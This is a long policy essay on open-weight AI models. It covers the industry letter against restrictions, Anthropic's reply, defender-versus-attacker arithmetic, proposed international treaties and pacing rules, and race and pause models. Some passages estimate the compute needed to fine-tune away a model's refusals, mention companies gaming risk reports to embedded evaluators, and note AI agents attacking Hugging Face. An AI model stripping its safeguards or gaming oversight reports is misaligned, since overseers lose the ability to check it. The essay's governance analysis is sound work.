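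Its most important claim for security is that defenders need models about as good as the attackers'. In July, for example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic*. A victim that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send sensitive records to another company during a break-in. It also avoids the risk that a hosted model's filters will block its analysis of the attack as if it were planning one.

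The signatories also argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, while anyone can test an open one. Researchers do gain a lot from having the weights. They can examine and change them, and can repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, whereas a company can alter or retire a hosted model at any time. However, the letter relies on a comparison with open-source software that is only partly apt, because a programmer can spot a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read trillions of parameters that way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, warns that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

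The economic benefits are easier to see. The same report, whose sponsors want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, found that American companies adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Taking such models away would be costly for these companies, whether or not the models caused any harm.

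The letter's most ambitious argument is about concentrated power. Its signatories fear that if only a few companies control advanced AI, a failure or breach at one of them could hurt everyone who depends on it, and customers would have little bargaining power. Open weights help because a developer can't switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded, or raise its price. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so hosting companies and medium-sized states benefit more than individuals do. Users also get an older model without the means to train the next one, so they still depend on whoever keeps publishing models. The House committee believes China intends to create this dependence, and it compares Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American networks later spent billions removing. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, since replacing a model is usually easier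 than removing telecoms hardware.

The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule would be sensible for most products but works less well for weights, because nobody can withdraw a published model once someone has demonstrated the harm it caused.

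### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei responded for Anthropic within days. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

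His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He points out that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. This worry has little to do with open weights, and publishing weights does little to prevent such an outcome. His argument, like the letter's, is about concentrated power, but it concerns states rather than companies.

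Amodei proposes stricter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants tests to settle whether open models carry more risk. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too.

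The two documents agree more than the public quarrel suggested. Both reject a ban and call for targeted measures against illicit distillation. The letter warns only against "premature restrictions" and doesn't mention mandatory testing, so a company could sign it and still support Amodei's tests.

The same test could still affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose two models are equally able to help with a biological attack. The closed model's developer can pass by adding filters, but the open model's developer can't rely on them and would have to remove the ability from the model or keep the weights private. For the most capable models, a neutral testing rule could therefore restrict open releases far more than closed ones. That may well be the right outcome, but it helps explain why advocates of open models distrust the proposal.

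### Who stands to gain

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models. Microsoft rents out the computing power to run them, as does Amazon, another signatory. DoorDash, which also signed, routes some of its work through Kimi and benefits from low prices. CrowdStrike signed too, although its researchers later documented attacks that used a DeepSeek model. It sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to publicise them.

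Anthropic sells closed models, and each of its three proposals would disadvantage its competitors. Chip controls would slow Chinese developers, and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's own product. In June the company told the US Senate that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it, according to Quartz (2026). Mandatory testing would also bind Anthropic, but a rich company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the position defensible in principle but notes the company's own interest in it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up entrenching the largest companies.

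OpenAI's position is harder to explain by self-interest. On 22 July, Axios described OpenAI as Anthropic's ally against open models. By 27 July, OpenAI and Google had both signed the letter, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter doesn't commit its signatories to publish anything, so signing it required little of them.

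These interests are a reason to check each side's claims but not to dismiss them. The claim most worth checking is the signatories' argument that broad access to capable models helps defenders, because this is where the documents actually disagree. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers gain more, and his main example is biology, which the letter never mentions.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

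One way to compare the domains is to ask how long people remain exposed after a dangerous ability becomes public. Let D be the time that defenders need to put protection in place, counted from the moment a closed model first has the ability. L is the open-weight lag, and A is the time that attackers need to turn a downloaded model into an attack. Then

exposure = D − L − A

If the result is negative, defenders finish first.

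In cyber defence, D can be short, because a software company that finds a flaw can write one fix and send it to every customer almost for free. Attackers are also fast. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) saw attackers exploit flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration, and 88% of that exploitation took place within 48 hours of publication. So A is close to zero, and defenders have to rely on the lag. If the lag is four months, an organisation that needs two months to fix its systems is safe, but one that needs three years is exposed for 32 months. Many organisations are slow to fix their systems. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda got in with keys that came from a 2022 file and that the victim had probably never replaced.

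The lag also helps only those defenders who can use the best closed models. Anthropic, for instance, has limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. A small hospital without such access gets a comparable model when the weights are released, on the same day as its attackers. The letter's case is strongest here, because withholding open models would leave that hospital worse off unless someone gave it another way to defend itself. Even with the weights, though, the hospital needs staff to act on what the model finds.

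The formula gives a much worse result in biology. Defenders can search their own software for the flaws an attacker would find, but nobody can make a vaccine for a pathogen before knowing what it is, so vaccine makers can start only after the attack and the lag gives them no head start. Even with enormous resources, the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to win approval after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and reaching most people took much longer. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case. AI may shorten the design stage, but companies still have to test vaccines on people and manufacture them.

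Some biological defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Governments can stockpile protective masks, improve ventilation in public buildings and require DNA suppliers to screen orders. They could put these measures in place during the lag if they started early enough. Anthropic (2026) includes such investment in its June policy framework, and nothing in the July letter conflicts with it. These defences would also work against people who use closed models or no AI at all, and don't require a rival's consent.

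The strongest evidence of harm is in cybersecurity, where defenders have a reasonable chance of keeping up and open models help some of them. There is little evidence of harm in biology, but a mistake there would be far harder to repair. That favours an agreement to hold back a narrow set of biological abilities, even before anyone has shown that open models provide them. A general limit on publishing capable weights is harder to justify, because it would give up most of the benefits and would have prevented few of the attacks so far.

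## What would the proposed international frameworks require?

Most people who propose international limits on AI worry more about developers building a system nobody can control than about attackers using published weights. They therefore want to stop, slow or supervise training. Open models matter to them mainly because outsiders could use them to catch up.

Four proposals cover most of the range of frameworks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The institute thinks such AI would probably kill everyone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contains a milder plan, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which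 would let developers continue unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues want an international body to certify countries whose regulators meet a common standard. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on states' ability to sabotage one another's AI projects.

The newest proposals would slow, or "pace", the leading companies. Employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which sets out a three-step plan for pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he published on 30 November, outlines American legislation.

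### What they would limit

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The ceiling is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training computation, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They would allow exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

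A cap on computation would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take less than 10^22 after about 4.2 years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and allows runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques from an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This restriction may be the hardest part of their treaty to accept, because governments would have to tell scientists which ideas they can't work on.

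The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also has a computation threshold, but crossing it triggers audits instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run.

Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, countries would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each would enforce them on its own developers. The proposal does not cap computation. It also excludes military AI, so it would not address the danger that worries Amodei most, a powerful model that an authoritarian government trains for its army.

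Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a framework that doesn't require states to agree on a limit. They argue that if a state raced for dominance in AI, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage its projects, and that fear of sabotage can deter all states from racing. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want states to keep advanced chips and the weights of the most dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

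Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists the five rules he wants instead. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as selling it. Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A regulator could block a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. The fifth rule would limit the speed of AI development.

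### How a speed limit would work

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on more capable models. An agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research, and that Amodei has said the wait could grow.

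The effect of a wait depends on how fast a company could build its next model without one. If that takes T days with the newest model's help, and the wait is W days, a new generation arrives every T + W days. With T at 180 days, a 14-day wait makes each generation take 8% longer, and a 90-day wait 50% longer. If AI cut T to 20 days, the same waits would add 70% and 450%. Companies would hardly notice a two-week wait today, but it would matter a lot if development became very fast, which is when Amodei wants a way to slow it down. The formula overstates the delay, though, because a company's staff and older models can keep working during the wait.

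The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations to reach the level he worries about. Anthropic's voluntary offer would then add at most 84 days in total, while the law Amodei proposes would add 360 to 540. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumption, the law might barely provide that much time, and the voluntary offer would fall far short.

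Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. So do Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Who would have to join

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join their treaty, starting with the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China paused too, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would form a council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the treaty's technical staff. Other powerful states might get seats later.

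Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard to include in an international agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest following its approach to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would need to include at least the countries where developers train models above the threshold. Trager and colleagues' scheme could start with a few large markets, because a country that stayed outside would lose trade with them. Deterrence requires only that rivals be able to find and damage each other's data centres, so no country has to join an agreement.

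Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, Anthropic committed on its own to admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. Third, governments would seek a deal with China. The second step could break competition law because rivals would be agreeing to slow down, so NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September he raised a speed limit on AI development as a subject for global talks. By November he was asking Congress to legislate one for American companies.

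### How they would check compliance

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

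The limit on cluster size makes the limit on training harder to evade. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a run that inspectors should be present for, but a banned run would take years. This safeguard depends on inspectors finding the larger clusters.

It also requires rivals to show each other valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues would log inspectors' access to training data and forbid them from taking storage devices out of the building, but they accept that sensitive information might leak.

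Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. Trager and colleagues would leave each government to inspect companies, and their international body would check only whether the government did so properly. They model this partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how countries oversee air safety. This arrangement would keep foreign inspectors out of company offices, but a state that wanted to protect a favoured developer could probably hide more. Deterrence depends on each state using its own spies.

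Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have access much like an employee's and could publish what they found, with some exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has also promised to. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. He also worries that companies less committed to safety could easily game the risk reports.

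### What would happen to violators

In the draft treaty, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Other members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. Members would also normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that refused to join. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could withdraw that access too.

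The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let its institutes order a developer to pause. Trager and colleagues would have member states ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and members could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go furthest, with responses that range from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Such attacks are dangerous because a state could mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, or the target could retaliate.

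Amodei's proposed penalties are domestic. A regulator could block training or release, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. For China, he instead wants Washington to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom.

### What they would mean for open weights

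Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people using weights that are already public. They would instead limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which would prevent large improvements but not small, dangerous changes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 on ten million tokens, probably more than enough to remove its refusals, would therefore take

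6 × (2.8 × 10^12) × 10^7 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about sixty times below the level at which anyone would have to report it.

Their treaty therefore has to come into force before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. They write that if running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. That would mean supervising a few companies if the model is closed, but everyone with enough hardware to run it if its weights are published.

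The computation threshold in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would apply whether or not the developer planned to publish the model's weights. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a certified country could regulate releases by its own developers. An import ban could punish a business that sold products built on an unapproved model, but it wouldn't stop a hobbyist or a criminal from downloading the weights. Publishing the weights of a highly dangerous model would defeat the non-proliferation part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy.

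In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory tests that would cover both open and closed models. The best open models trail by four to eight months and the waiting period lasts two or three, so a company's newest model would normally still be ahead of anything its rivals could download when the wait ended. Competition from open models becomes a risk if companies repeat the wait with every generation while outsiders don't wait at all.

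| Proposal | What it limits | Who must join | How members check | Response to violations | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research into better methods | The US and China first, then nearly everyone | Chip registers, inspectors, monitored data centres | Sanctions, then disruption; no chips for outsiders | Existing weights stay in use; further training capped at 10^23 FLOP |
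| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training above a threshold, if auditors find too much risk | Countries that host large training runs | Audits overseen by AI safety institutes | Orders to pause | Same threshold for open and closed models |
| Certified regulators | Civilian AI that falls below minimum standards | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | International audits of national regulators | Import bans and chip export controls | Each country regulates its own developers; downloads can cross borders |
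| Deterrence and non-proliferation | Bids for dominance; access by rogue actors | Rival powers, without a treaty; chip suppliers | Intelligence services | Sabotage, up to physical attack | Dangerous weights must stay secret |
| Pacing | Speed of self-improvement; models without matching safeguards | One company, then democracies, then China | Embedded evaluators and mandatory tests | Regulators block training or release | Same tests for open and closed models |

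### Which plans need the frontier to stay small?

Scher and colleagues' treaty depends most openly on there being few possible violators. They think it can work because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. They warn that the treaty could become unverifiable if the hardware spreads or if a method emerges that needs far less computation. The ban on research is partly meant to keep frontier training expensive.

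The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a similar weakness. Auditors would miss any dangerous model trained below the threshold, and distillation makes such models more likely. The parties could lower the threshold, but they would then have more developers to audit.

Deterrence requires targets that are large enough to find and few enough to attack. It could still work if many groups had open models a few months old, as long as trying to build superintelligence still required an enormous data centre. If it didn't, rivals might not know whom to threaten. The non-proliferation half would be at risk sooner, because it fails as soon as somebody publishes a sufficiently dangerous model.

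Of the proposed frameworks, certification is best suited to a world with many AI developers, because a certified country could license many of them, just as aviation authorities oversee many airlines. It would still work for companies that want customers abroad, but it would do much less about a group that secretly trained a model as a weapon, or a state willing to give up foreign trade in AI.

Parts of the pacing plan would also still work. Evaluators could still find problems at companies that give them access, and defenders could use test results to learn what new models can do. But slowing a handful of American companies would no longer slow the frontier if dozens of others could reach it.

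Almost anyone can now obtain a capable open model, but only a few developers can train one, and they are a few months behind the frontier. The treaties that limit training were designed for this situation, and they become less useful as more developers can build such models.

### Do treaties bind only the careful?

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argued that the United States should refuse binding limits on its AI industry. It was published in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. McBride and Thierer wrote that states cheat when they think their security is at stake and that authoritarian states will never be bound at all, so a treaty would slow the United States while its rivals caught up or moved ahead. They noted that China had recently declined to sign even a non-binding document on military AI.

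This is a strong argument against restraint by one side, but Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would bind both the United States and China. Its council couldn't act without China, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each large training run. The treaty would use verification to catch cheating and would deny chips to countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues concede that a secret state project might escape detection, and that leaders might then have to choose between tolerating it and racing against it. They also concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, but they consider this justified because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

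Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share McBride and Thierer's doubt that rivals will keep their promises, but they propose a different policy, which relies on rivals' fear of sabotage. This policy doesn't depend on good faith, but states would have to judge each other's intentions correctly under pressure.

The objection fits Amodei's November plan better, since an American law wouldn't slow DeepSeek or Moonshot. He believes American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their present pace and each American generation were delayed by the full 90 days, that lead would be gone after two to four generations. He replies that tighter controls on chips and distillation would preserve the lead and buy time for caution. Zvi agrees, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates. If Chinese developers can get around the controls, however,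 Amodei's plan has the flaw that McBride and Thierer describe.

They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials, whereas inspecting AI would require access to models, data and code that companies guard closely. The cost of training was also falling. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic show that companies will grant more access than seemed likely in January 2025. But Anthropic invited those evaluators, and letting Chinese officials read an American company's training code would be a much bigger step.

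McBride and Thierer also object that people can't agree on what "safe" AI means even within one country, let alone between democracies and dictatorships. A limit set in FLOP avoids much of this disagreement because anyone can count operations. But members would still have to agree on which research methods to approve and when to lift the ban. Governments could avoid more of the disagreement by covering only dangers they all recognise, such as AI help with biological weapons.

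McBride and Thierer do say it is wise for countries to talk to each other about AI safety. Their case is much weaker against exchanging incident reports or comparing tests, because a country that does either honestly loses little if the other side cheats.

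## How does a competitor outside an agreement change the reasons to join it?

An outsider with capable open models can undermine an agreement to slow AI development by building what the members agreed not to build and serving customers whose needs the members no longer meet. The damage depends mostly on how far the outsider is behind the members and whether it can keep advancing after they stop.

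### Why a close rival makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that later researchers have built on, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

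A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the two are equal, which happens at

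s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if µ is larger than en. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. In a crowded race each team seldom expects to win, so it seldom expects its own carelessness to matter, but cutting a corner helps it just as much as before.

When teams know each other's capabilities, how safe the leader can be depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. To beat a leader with safety level s, the second team has to lower its own safety level to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It prefers to hold back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With e = 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means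 a 90% chance of disaster.

A rival can therefore make the leader less safe without winning. In this version of the model, only the second-placed team affects the leader's safety.

Much of this depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the first AI will be so powerful that nothing built later matters. So far commercial AI hasn't worked like that. A developer that releases a model four months late still finds customers, and if the weights are public, the model can still do harm. They also assume that precautions always slow development, and that each team chooses once, with no chance to bargain with the others or punish them. If customers pay more for reliable models, developers have less reason to skimp on precautions than this analysis suggests.

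The result about the number of teams has an exception too. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that didn't need to cut corners.

Another assumption is that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later race model in which a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, which gives that developer a selfish reason to be careful. Real harms include both kinds. A company whose AI agents break into someone else's network faces legal consequences, while a loss of control over AI would affect people who had nothing to do with it.

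### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is usually more dangerous when teams know more about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this depends on how much luck is involved. They model two states, and the state with the better score k (capability minus safety) no longer wins for certain. Its chance of winning is

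1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the better state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. Races mostly get more dangerous as m rises, because cutting a corner buys more. When m is high, states that can see each other's capabilities take more risks than states that can't. When m is lower the result flips, because states that learn they are far apart stop competing so hard.

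Anyone can test an open-weight model, so a closed developer can find out roughly how close Moonshot's models are to its own, while Moonshot has to guess what OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released. If a lead of a few months matters little, this knowledge should make the leaders feel less pressure to rush. If they believe that AI will soon speed up its own development, so that even a small lead could be decisive, the same test results would push them to hurry.

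Leaders in a race can also speed up because they overestimate a rival. In October 1957, Khrushchev boasted about how fast Soviet factories were producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, but it suggests some caution about benchmark results that only the developer has checked.

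Another variation drops the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9, and states know nothing about capabilities, each state chooses a safety level 45% lower than under the original assumption. This variation is the closest to open weights, because the safeguards on Kimi K3.1 Pro matter whether or not Moonshot ever leads.

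A longer lead may not make the follower more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Volunteers may not behave like company boards, but the finding counts against a theory in which distant followers give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states in a race, a laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable.

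A leader could also offer the follower benefits in exchange for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For AI, the leaders could perhaps offer help with cyber defence or medical research. They would have to choose carefully, because much of what helps with those things also helps a developer train better models.

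### Can publishing weaken a race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the danger. In his main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two companies would take about 28 months and four about 15, while a common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would also slow down, but by less.

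Gan then supposes that every company publishes its findings at once. No company can get ahead by hurrying, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. His numbers also come from a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a figure that is assumed rather than estimated.

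If open developers can match every closed model within four to eight months, being first is worth only what a company can earn in that time. This might make the leading companies less eager to race because they would gain less from winning, or more eager because they would have to keep replacing products as customers became able to download open equivalents. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

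### How long could the leaders pause?

None of these models says how many months an open follower would allow. A much simpler one does, though it is only an illustration. Suppose the leaders and the best open developer advance at the same speed, with the open developer L months behind. A share d of the follower's progress depends on the leaders' progress, because it distils their models or copies their methods. If the leaders stop, the follower carries on at 1 − d of its old speed and catches up after

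L / (1 − d) months

With a lag of 4 months, the leaders could pause for 4 months if d = 0, 8 months if d = 0.5 and 16 months if d = 0.75 before the follower overtook them.

A shorter pause of P months shortens the lead by (1 − d) × P months. With d = 0.5, the American lead, as Amodei estimates it, would last through four to eight of his 90-day waits, twice as many as if the follower learned nothing from the leaders (d = 0).

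The model also shows how far a pause delays public access to a dangerous capability that the leaders already have. Without a pause, the capability becomes public after L months. A pause delays this by

d × P months

until the follower catches up, after which a longer pause makes no difference to that capability. If d = 0, the leaders' pause delays public access by nothing, however long it lasts. If d = 0.5 and the lag is 4 months, the delay reaches 4 months once the pause has lasted 8.

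A pause that also binds the follower delays access by the full length of the pause and leaves the lead unchanged. The table compares this with a pause that binds only the leader, using an 8-month pause and a 4-month lag.

| d | Follower catches up after | Leaders' position after pausing alone | Delay if leaders pause alone | Delay if the follower pauses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months behind | None | 8 months |
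| 0.5 | 8 months | Level | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.75 | 16 months | 2 months ahead | 6 months | 8 months |

The less the follower depends on the leaders, the more the benefit of a pause depends on getting the follower to join.

Pausing alone also gives defenders less warning of later capabilities. Suppose d = 0.5 and the leaders pause for 4 months. Their newest capability becomes public after 6 months instead of 4, so defenders get two extra months to prepare for it. But the lead shrinks to 2 months, so defenders get only two months' warning of the next capability. If the follower catches up, new capabilities may appear first in public weights, with no warning.

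The formula is probably too kind to a pause, because it assumes that the follower stops learning from the leaders on the day they stop. In reality the leaders' existing models would still be on sale, and the follower could go on distilling them until it drew level. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has the follower's learning fade as the gap closes. In terms of d, his catch-up time is

L × ln(1 / (1 − d)) / d

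With a lag of 4 months, that gives 5.5 months instead of 8 when d = 0.5, and 7.4 months instead of 16 when d = 0.75. A pause can delay public access by at most about 1.5 months instead of 4 in the first case, and about 3.4 months instead of 12 in the second.

The value of d is uncertain, and estimates of it depend on the formula used. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up imply that d is 0.5 in the simple formula and 0.8 in Gan's. Neither value is a measurement, because the twelve-month figure is a judgment about countries, not open models.

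The benefit to the leaders of the extra months is also unclear. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the lead over a rival as a deadline for safety work. In his scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from later models every 2.9 months. Four months would cut the danger by about 60%, and eight months about 85%. But Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is much less productive than he assumes, a pause this short would achieve little.

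### Leakage

The calculation so far leaves out any change in the follower's own efforts when the leaders stop. In practice, some customers, investors and researchers would probably leave the paused companies for the follower and help it speed up. If this leakage adds a quarter of the follower's old speed and d is 0.5, the follower moves at three quarters of its old speed and catches up in 5.3 months instead of 8. If leakage adds as much speed as the follower loses by having nobody to learn from, the pause doesn't delay public access.

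How much business companies lose to a competitor outside the agreement probably depends on what the agreement restricts. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The companies would keep earning money from their existing models, and most customers would have no reason to leave until a rival offered something better. With a release standard that kept a finished model off the market, however, the developer would lose sales immediately.

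### What if the follower agrees to pause?

An agreement that binds both sides solves the problem of an outside competitor but gives each side a reason to cheat. In Gan's example of two countries, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the pausing country finds out in time, it restarts and both race. With those payoffs, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating worse than pausing.

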